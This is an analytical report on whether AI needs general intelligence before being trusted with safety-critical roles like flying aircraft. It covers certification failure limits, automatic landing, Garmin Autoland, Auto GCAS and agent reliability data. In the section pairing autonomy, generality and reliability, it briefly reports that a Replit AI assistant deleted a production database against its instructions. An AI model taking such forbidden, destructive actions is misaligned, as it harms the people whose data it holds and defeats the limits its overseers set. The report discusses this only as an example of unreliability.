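# Does AI Need General Intelligence Before It Can Be Trusted to Fly Aircraft and Do Other Safety-Critical Work?

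## The claim and the two arguments for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, including tasks its makers did not build it for. Today's aircraft instead use narrow systems, such as autopilots and collision-warning computers, which engineers built for a fixed set of tasks in stated conditions. Some people hold that no machine should take over flying, or any other safety-critical work (work in which a failure can kill or seriously injure someone), until it has general intelligence. Others think a narrow system is enough if its failures are rare, their effects are limited, and there is good evidence for both. Aviation is well suited to this debate because computers already do much of the flying and regulators publish numerical limits on how often equipment may fail.

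Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, wrote in his August 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that he "wouldn't trust a self-driving plane". He was aboard a Boeing 747 at the time, and although the autopilot flew much of the nine-hour trip, he was glad of the human crew. The essay is mostly about cars and does not propose AGI as the solution. He argues that learned systems rely too much on the data they have seen and too little on reasoning, which is only one premise of the claim.

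### Three readings of the claim

"AI needs general intelligence before anyone can trust it" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them very differently.

The broad reading of the claim is that every safety-critical role requires AGI. A single narrow system that does one such job acceptably, without a person checking each action, is enough to refute it.

On the captain reading, narrow systems may do a great deal aboard the aircraft, and AGI is required only when a machine replaces the captain and no human in the cockpit or on the ground can take over. Autopilots don't refute this reading, because a captain can take over from them. The case is not purely hypothetical, since EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, has released draft guidance for comment that also covers operations in which the human is remote or absent.

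On the sufficiency reading, AGI alone would be enough to make a system trustworthy. This does not follow from either of the other two readings. Pilots have general intelligence, but airlines still train them, test them and give them checklists.

In this report, to trust a system means to accept it in a stated role based on evidence about how it behaves in that role. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoids the word "trust". In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, the agency treats AI as an algorithm or a computer, holds the designer responsible for showing that it is safe, and warns that describing AI in human terms blurs that responsibility. In the FAA's view, an AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot.

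### What flight computers do, and what learning changes

Autopilots do less than the name suggests. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, the two-axis autopilot in most light aircraft controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right). It can hold a heading and an altitude on its own, and when coupled to a navigation system it can fly a programmed course or follow the glideslope, the descent path to the runway. The flight management system is another computer, which combines navigation, aircraft performance and route planning. At the highest level of automation in the University of Dubuque's *Automation Management SOP*, a flight-school procedure, this computer supplies the vertical and lateral guidance and the autopilot steers. The pilot still has to choose the modes and notice when the wrong one is active, and the CFI Notebook's *Flight Management & Autopilot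 Systems* lists confusion about modes among the risks of managing the automation badly. The autopilot also does not assess whether the destination is still a good choice.

Conventional flight software consists of rules that people wrote. For instance, if the aircraft climbs above the selected altitude, a rule lowers the nose by an amount that depends on the size of the error. An engineer can trace each rule to a requirement on the system, and that requirement to one on the aircraft. With machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its outputs fit them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to find the corners of a runway in a camera image, without anyone writing down what a runway corner looks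 like.

A large network may hold thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic, and the FAA accepts that no one can trace those weights to the higher-level requirements in the usual way. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional methods. Valentin and colleagues observe that engineers often fall back on testing the network with data held back from training, and that good results there may reveal little about inputs unlike the test set.

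The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which engineers freeze before it flies, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can examine a frozen network once per version, but for a system that keeps changing they would have to assure the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic. Whether a system is learned is also a separate question from how general it is. The runway finder is learned and extremely narrow. A language model, a network trained to predict text, is also learned, but people can use it for a huge variety of tasks, and it is what most people now have in mind when they worry about general AI in a cockpit.

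### How rare a failure has to be

Certification of large transport aircraft is based on failure conditions. A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aircraft or the people aboard, together with the faults that can cause it. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ranks these conditions by severity and limits how often each class may occur, except for the class below "minor", which has no effect on safety.

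| Class | Typical effect | Expected frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Several times across many aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times in the life of the whole type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
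| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the whole type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure is one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Valentin and colleagues count roughly forty million commercial flights a year. If each lasts two and a half hours, they total 100 million hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit on every aircraft would occur about once a decade.

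British regulators arrived at the number while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system faults together. Checking the sum of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

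10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

So the figure applies to one failure condition at a time, and the FAA explicitly denies that it is a target for the aircraft's overall accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough by itself. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is calculated to be, and a favourable calculation does not count if experience shows that the failure happens. Valentin and colleagues put actual fatal accident rates within one to two orders of magnitude of 10⁻⁹. That compares a total from every cause with a limit on a single failure condition, so the match is looser than it sounds, but it gives an idea of the record that an AI flying aircraft would have to equal.

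The limit also varies with the type of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas. The FAA expects much less of small drones, and it wants developers to gain experience with AI on those and on experimental aircraft before moving to airliners. Anyone who holds the broad reading has to explain why general intelligence should be required for every aircraft in this range, from small drones to airliners.

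Safety assessments do not include a probability of crew error, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate one. Instead, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. Specialists review that assumption and sometimes test it in a simulator. A designer who removes the crew has to supply something in its place. I think this shows only that the failure rates of the existing equipment do not settle the captain reading, not that the replacement must be an AGI.

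### The argument from novelty

The first argument for the claim starts from what the job contains:

1. Sooner or later the role will bring situations that no designer foresaw and no training data covered.
2. Only general reasoning can meet such situations.
3. Nobody should trust a system with the role unless it can meet them.
4. So nobody should trust a system that lacks general reasoning with the role.

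Engineers call the rare situations in premise 1 edge cases, and most of the published argument about them concerns cars. Marcus had been making this point since at least 2016, when he gave the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that they should stop and wait, but a car may fail to interpret the crowd. In 2023 he added the example of a driverless car stuck in wet concrete, and he applied the point to medicine, home robots and "mission-critical" machine learning in general.

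The roboticist Rodney Brooks collected examples from driving in his 2017 essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. In one, he reached the end of his own one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only legal route onward. Every way out meant driving the wrong way down a one-way street. A driverless car would have to decide to break the law in that situation. It would also have to distinguish a police officer's hand signals from those of an impatient delivery driver, and behave safely while a tow-truck operator crawled underneath it.

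In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), Brooks argued that an AGI ought to be able to drive, that good driving was still decades off, and that AGI must therefore be even further off. This makes driving a minimum requirement for AGI, but Brooks wrote plainly that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence. When a reader credited him with the view that the lack of AGI was holding cars back, he replied that he had not said so.

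In a post on the forum LessWrong, kraemahz (2022) asked, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* "AGI-complete" is a play on a term from computer science and means, roughly, so hard that only an AGI could do it. kraemahz was worried about odd roads, but also about hostile people, who might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers. One reply was that humans do not handle these situations especially well either. Another was that a car needs to make only the sort of decision that a person makes in a few seconds. Forum replies prove nothing about cars, but these two show where the argument is weak. The first bears on premise 3, because if human drivers fail a standard, it cannot be the one we apply to them. The second bears on premise 2.

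All of these texts predate large-scale driverless taxi services, and parts of them are now out of date. In May 2019 Brooks wrote that every experimental deployment on public roads still had a safety person in the vehicle. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in ten US markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. It has also announced an expansion in five cities that adds nearly 250 square miles of territory. These cars drive without AGI, which counts heavily against the broad reading.

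It is weaker evidence against the captain reading, because remote staff still help the cars. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, now thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding, but he discusses at length the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it says they got through more than 7,000 such lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm the choice. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The designers had planned for dark traffic lights, but their arrangements could not handle so many at once. The cars could wait where they were, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

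*Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?*, a column written soon after August 2020 for the aviation news site AVweb, comes closest to directly denying premise 2 for flying itself. It was a reply to Jerry Gregoire, founder of the flight-simulator company Redbird, who had argued that computers will never replace pilots. The columnist argued that flying "doesn't take exceptional intelligence" and that training methods and regulation have made it look harder than it is. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that picks an airport and lands a light aircraft there, works with careful programming and very little computing power. The column also cites an August 2020 contest in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights.

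These examples are good evidence that machines can handle the controls and some of the analysis, but weaker evidence that they can handle novel situations, since a dogfight under fixed rules and a landing at a suitable airport are both tasks that somebody specified in advance. The column leaves open whether an AI pilot would have coped better than the crews in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the hardest case it raises.

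I think certification practice departs from the argument at premise 3. The FAA requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable; it doesn't require equipment to handle every situation. A system can therefore pass even if an unforeseen situation would defeat it, as long as that situation is rare enough. But a designer can estimate the frequency of a known hazard much more easily than that of an unforeseen one.

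### The argument from unreliability

The second argument starts from the general AI that already exists:

1. Today's general AI makes errors and presents them with confidence.
2. It makes them far more often than a safety-critical role allows.
3. Nobody can predict when the errors will come, and nobody can contain their effects.
4. So nobody should trust today's general AI with a safety-critical role.

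Brooks accepts premise 1 but rejects half of premise 3. He says language models produce what sounds like an answer. He expects useful products to come from companies that learn to constrain the models with other mechanisms, which he says do not yet exist for most applications.

Some arithmetic shows how heavily the argument depends on premise 3. Suppose an AI makes one decision a minute in flight and gets one in a million wrong. Its error rate is then 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 60,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the limit unaided, the AI could make at most one error in 60 billion decisions. But this limit applies only if every error would bring down the aircraft. A different limit applies if a simpler system catches most of the bad outputs, or if a bad output would only add to the crew's workload. Premise 2 therefore has no fixed meaning until we know what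 the AI is connected to.

According to the AVweb columnist, Gregoire argues for "never" using a more drastic version of premise 3, based on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. This does not establish "never", because it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove that a particular program finishes on time, and they can keep critical programs simple enough for such a proof.

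Even if all its premises hold, the argument from unreliability doesn't show that AI needs general intelligence. It applies to language models and similar systems, not to the runway finder or the autopilot. People reach the larger claim by combining the two arguments. They take novelty to rule out narrow systems and unreliability to rule out today's general ones, and conclude that we must wait for AGI. But waiting would help only if an AGI made far fewer confident errors than today's general systems, or made them in ways that engineers could predict and contain. Neither is part of the definition of AGI, since a system could match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks and still be wrong as often as they are.

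## Autonomy, generality and reliability are different properties

The definition of AGI covers only the range of tasks a system can do, not how often it fails or how much people let it do unsupervised. Debates about AI pilots tend to confuse these three properties, so a "more advanced" system sounds broader, more independent and more dependable.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or checking each action. Whoever deploys the system partly decides this, since the same software can propose a turn for the pilot to accept or make the turn itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do. Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function, in stated conditions, for a stated time. A system is therefore reliable only with respect to a particular function, conditions and period. An autopilot can be extremely reliable at holding an altitude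 but unable to choose a field for a forced landing.

### Two scales, and what they leave out

The best-known scheme for grading general AI treats generality and autonomy separately. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance against that of people in five steps: emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). It applies these steps to both narrow and general systems, rating the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. A separate scale for autonomy runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that acts by itself. The paper argues that better systems make more autonomy possible, but that people may have good reasons to choose less of it for a particular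 job.

Neither scale measures reliability in the engineering sense. A percentile compares a system's usual performance with that of people, whereas aircraft certification sets absolute limits on rare failures. A system could beat 99% of pilots on a flying test and still, once in ten thousand flights, do something that no pilot would do.

EASA's scale measures only autonomy, meaning how a person and a machine divide the work, so a system of any breadth could be at any level. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with one as a team, and Level 3 is "advanced automation". EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* deferred Level 3, which the agency added in June 2026, AVweb reports. One worked example in the guidance is a tool that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. Another proposed cockpit system, FOR-DEC AI from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, has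 the much broader job of helping crews compare options and spot uncertainty. But Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions, so the system's broader range gives it no extra authority.

Autonomy does not require AI. On a panel covered by Aerospace America, experts from NASA and industry distinguished between the two. Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the air-taxi company Joby, described autonomy as a set of behaviours and AI as one way of producing them. Natasha Neogi of NASA added that the space industry has built autonomous systems without AI. The panellists, several of whom work for companies that want to certify automated aircraft, also rejected the claim that AI systems are unsafe. Settling that question would take far more evidence, but the distinction between autonomy and AI doesn't depend on the answer.

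### An example of each combination

Existing machines cover most combinations of the three properties, where "reliable" means reliable enough for the job in question. Two examples in the table need explanation. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the company Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost all surfaces, but it failed on one very high-friction carpet. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (live data in use), although its instructions forbade this.

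| Who checks each action? | Range | Reliable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Narrow | Yes | A driverless metro on its own closed track |
| Nobody | Narrow | No | Fauna's walking robot on unfamiliar flooring |
| Nobody | General | Yes | No AI so far; a human airline captain |
| Nobody | General | No | Replit's assistant |
| A person | Narrow | Yes | A pocket calculator |
| A person | Narrow | No | The next-word suggestions on a phone |
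| A person | General | Yes | No AI so far; a human first officer |
| A person | General | No | A frontier language model drafting code for a programmer to review |

Only people fill the two rows that combine generality with reliability. This could support the captain reading, because the only proven replacement for a captain is another general intelligence. However, the metro shows that a machine can run without a driver or generality if its surroundings are simple enough. The question for aviation is whether anyone can make a flight's surroundings that simple, or build a narrow system that copes with them as they are.

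### From a time horizon to a failure rate

Most of the recent data on how often general AI fails comes from tests of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

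Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to turn such a figure into a failure rate. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

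S(t) = e^(−λt)

Success half the time at 27 hours means that:

λ = ln 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.026 failures per hour

and the longest task with a 99% chance of success is:

t = −ln 0.99 ÷ λ ≈ 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes.

Each additional nine in the success rate divides the time for which that rate holds by ten. A 99.9% success rate holds for a little over two minutes, and a 99.9999% rate holds for about a seventh of a second.

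The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight hour, and 0.026 is about 26 million times that. On this model the failure rate halves whenever the horizon doubles, so closing the gap would take nearly 25 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the agent would reach the limit in seven or eight years, but its half-life would by then be 79,000 years of human work. Nobody can set a task of that length, so no test of this kind could confirm that an agent had met the limit.

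### Why the comparison is loose

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent that fails at one of them usually produces a program that doesn't work, which harms nobody, and the task can be tried again. The aviation limit applies to failures that kill people, so in this respect the figure of 26 million makes the agent look worse than it is.

In other respects it makes the agent look better. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few are "punishing". A flight has limited fuel and shares the sky with other aircraft, and some mistakes near the ground leave no time to recover. λ is also measured per hour of human work, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster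 than people at the tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would fail about 0.13 times per hour of clock time.

Agents also do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026 on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Broken down by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this sort to calculate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about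 43 seconds.

The failure rate probably isn't constant, though. A constant rate that gives 80% success at 16 minutes would leave about 8% at three hours, but OpenAI measured 46% on tasks of roughly that length. Agents do better on long tasks than Ord's first model predicts from their results on short ones. Ord has since abandoned that model and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task.

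That change shortens the estimated horizon at high reliability. The usual next step is to fit a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter. A shape of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 gives a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that earlier fits for the best models gave shapes between 0.6 and 0.9. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, those shapes put the 99% horizon between one and fifteen minutes, because an agent that tends to fail early fails more often on short tasks.

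Zhao argues that horizon curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, but that rate is higher for some tasks than for others, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from those with low rates. The combined curve then flattens out, as it would if the failure rate fell during each task. To separate the two explanations, Zhao compares repeated runs of the same task. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, this comparison suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. The result rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

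The differences between tasks matter more for deployment than the shape of the curve. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. If engineers could tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes, they could restrict it to those, in effect turning a general system into a narrow one. But "always" is based on only a handful of attempts. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will pass all six more than half the time.

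Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. METR says this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. The 23-minute figure falls in that range, so a shorter task might not help the agent much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 99% horizon anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes. The 23-minute figure is therefore only a rough guide, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, an agent acting unaided would still be hundreds of thousands of times over the limit.

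### Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

On Ord's first model they must, because a longer horizon is just a lower failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues reached a less cheerful result by measuring something different. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and broke reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
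- **Robustness:** whether it still works when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They used 26 airline tasks from it, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed the format of the data.

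Over those 24 months the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting the same task.

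Recent models did break the rules of the customer service job less often, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But a pilot or a monitoring system would also need to identify which particular answers are unreliable, and on GAIA the models' confidence was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the gap between capability and reliability comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. One that improves from solving the task 20% of the time to 80% scores 0.36 both before and after, although it now fails only a quarter as often, which an aircraft engineer would call a large gain in reliability. Failure rates could therefore have fallen while the scores stayed flat, and the time horizons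 suggest that failure rates have fallen quickly. The scores still show that a more capable agent isn't automatically a more consistent one, at least on these two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that different software around the models could have changed the results, and that they relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

Their recommendation for deployment is about autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work first, but it is unacceptable if its output takes effect directly. Aircraft certification follows similar reasoning, and the required reliability doesn't depend on how general the system is in either case.

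### Language models in control of a robot

Software tasks leave out the physical side of flying. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting.

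The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but its results varied sharply by task. It succeeded every time at crossing a warehouse without disturbing the packages, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If each task had ten attempts, Astra succeeded in 21 of the 60 attempts at the other tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once.

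The balance controller is a narrow system doing a job that the general one apparently cannot do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its own robot tests that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. An airliner's captain and autopilot already divide the work this way.

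On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, Understanding Robots found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite weakness: they were more precise but could not handle variations in meaning. Astra had the highest average score for a time, but Understanding Robots notes that a couple more precision tasks might have put another model ahead.

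Reliability can also change while the model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all 10, in about a quarter of the time. The sample is small, but the improvement came from the software between the model and the arms and required no increase in general intelligence.

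## Narrow systems that already act alone in flight

Driverless metros work because their builders closed off the track. Airports and aircraft manufacturers similarly simplified landing more than fifty years ago. An airliner landing in thick fog follows two radio beams from equipment beside the runway, one for the centreline and one for the descent path. The system aboard has to follow the beams, level off just above the ground and, on more capable aircraft, steer along the runway until the aircraft slows down. Sofema Online, an aviation training company, dates the first approval of automatic landing to 1968 and the first landing in the lowest visibility category to January 1969. Control rules written by people are enough for this job, so the system doesn't need to learn anything from training data.

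### Landing when the pilots cannot see

European rules require automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) also bars manufacturers from making their failure figures look better by arguing that crews use automatic landing only occasionally.

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets the accuracy required of automatic landing systems. On average, each of three errors may occur only about once in a million landings: touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway, touching down more than 823 metres past it, and putting the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. The limit for a wingtip or engine hitting the ground before the wheels is one in ten million. Nobody can fly enough test landings to measure rates this low, so manufacturers calculate them by simulation and check the simulation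 against real landings, typically about 100.

That method depends on knowing what can vary, including wind, turbulence, weight, balance, the quality of the radio beams and the shape of the ground before the runway. Engineers have usable models of all of these. The approval covers only the conditions that the evidence covers. A manufacturer that wants approval for landings with one engine out has to demonstrate those too, but it doesn't have to consider the failure of a second engine.

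A landing system's design determines what happens when its equipment fails. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) calls a system fail-passive if a fault leaves the aircraft steady but the pilot has to take over the landing. A fail-operational system can finish the landing with its remaining equipment. For example, if one of three autopilots fails, the other two can still check each other. Fail-operational systems have an alert height of at least 100 feet and normally no more than 300. The crew generally abandons the approach if one of the redundant systems fails above that height, but ignores the fault and lets the landing continue if it fails below.

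An airliner on a normal three-degree approach at 140 knots descends about 12 feet per second, so it covers the last 300 feet of height in about 24 seconds and the last 100 in roughly eight. The most demanding type of operation has no decision height, the height at which pilots must abandon the landing unless they can see enough to continue, so they may see nothing useful before the wheels touch. They still choose to use the system, and they watch its instruments and can climb away at any moment, but no one checks the steering against the view outside. This already meets the broad reading's own test for a counterexample.

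Part of the reliability of these landings comes from equipment on the ground. The airport has installed beams that mark the way to the runway, so the aircraft doesn't have to interpret an unfamiliar one. EASA expects the chance of undetected false guidance from the beams to be no more than one in two billion.

### Garmin Autoland and its one real emergency

When the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland emergency system in 2020, Aerospace America pointed out that airliners with automatic landing had no process for starting it if the whole crew was incapacitated. Regulators deal with that risk by requiring airliners to carry more than one pilot. Garmin built Autoland for smaller aircraft, which often fly with only one.

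Autoland makes more decisions than an airliner's system does, using only conventional programming. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* describes how it then selects an airport, plans a route that accounts for terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control and lands. It also lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

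The FAA approved Garmin's emergency landing system without requiring anything like a pilot's range of abilities. Some existing rules assume that a pilot is flying, and an emergency landing system may be unable to comply with them, according to a June 2025 list of certification issues for small aircraft from the FAA (2025). The manufacturer has to identify those rules and show what other features give the same level of safety, and the FAA decides case by case. The list has a separate item for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing in normal operations, for which the FAA had only started to draft a policy. Garmin's spokeswoman told Aerospace America in 2020 that a system for routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

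An emergency system can be allowed to fail more often than a routine one because the alternative is worse. If the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative to Autoland is probably a crash, so even a version that failed one time in ten would save most of the people aboard. A routine system replaces a healthy pilot who almost never crashes. The emergency system must still meet strict limits on taking control or interfering when nothing is wrong.

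AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*, written shortly before the approval, lists the system's limits. Its designers assumed the aircraft would be working. If the engine stops, the autopilot will keep the speed high enough to avoid a stall, but the aircraft will probably come down away from an airport with its wheels up. At an airfield without a control tower, the aircraft could encounter another on the runway, so the software favours airports with towers. An incapacitated pilot slumped on the controls could also interfere with the system.

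The first use of Garmin's Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway and landed safely.

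Both pilots were conscious throughout. Their company says they left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use part of the system without the rest. They watched it and were ready to take over. The landing is better evidence than any demonstration flight that Autoland can land an aircraft in bad weather during a real emergency, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had been able to step in.

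The automatic radio message wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation", and the controller, who could not reach the crew, cleared the aircraft to land on any runway. The message came from a fixed script, whose writers had not allowed for two healthy pilots choosing to let the system continue. The error did little harm here, since the emergency was real and other traffic had to keep clear anyway. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation.

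By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland (Garmin, 2026), but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only that one real activation. The FAA's acceptance of the system is therefore based on design evidence and tests, with almost no record of use in emergencies.

### Avoiding the ground and other aircraft

Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight, while other systems change an aircraft's path for a few seconds and then return control. The international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) observes in *C.5.9 ATM Consideration* that manufacturers are increasingly fitting equipment that can change an aircraft's path without the crew, mainly as a safety net.

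The clearest military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force put into service on the F-16 in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up, are concentrating on a target, or have passed out in a hard turn. Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could pull up in time, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

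Its engineers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. That order explains why the system waits so long to act. Acting earlier would save a few more aircraft but also interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots would switch it off. The software needs a terrain map and a model of how the F-16 manoeuvres, but it doesn't have to determine why the pilot has stopped flying, and it uses no machine learning.

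In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive at about the speed of sound. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive while the student was just regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. Each save is much stronger evidence than a successful demonstration, because the pilot had already failed to act and a crash was seconds away.

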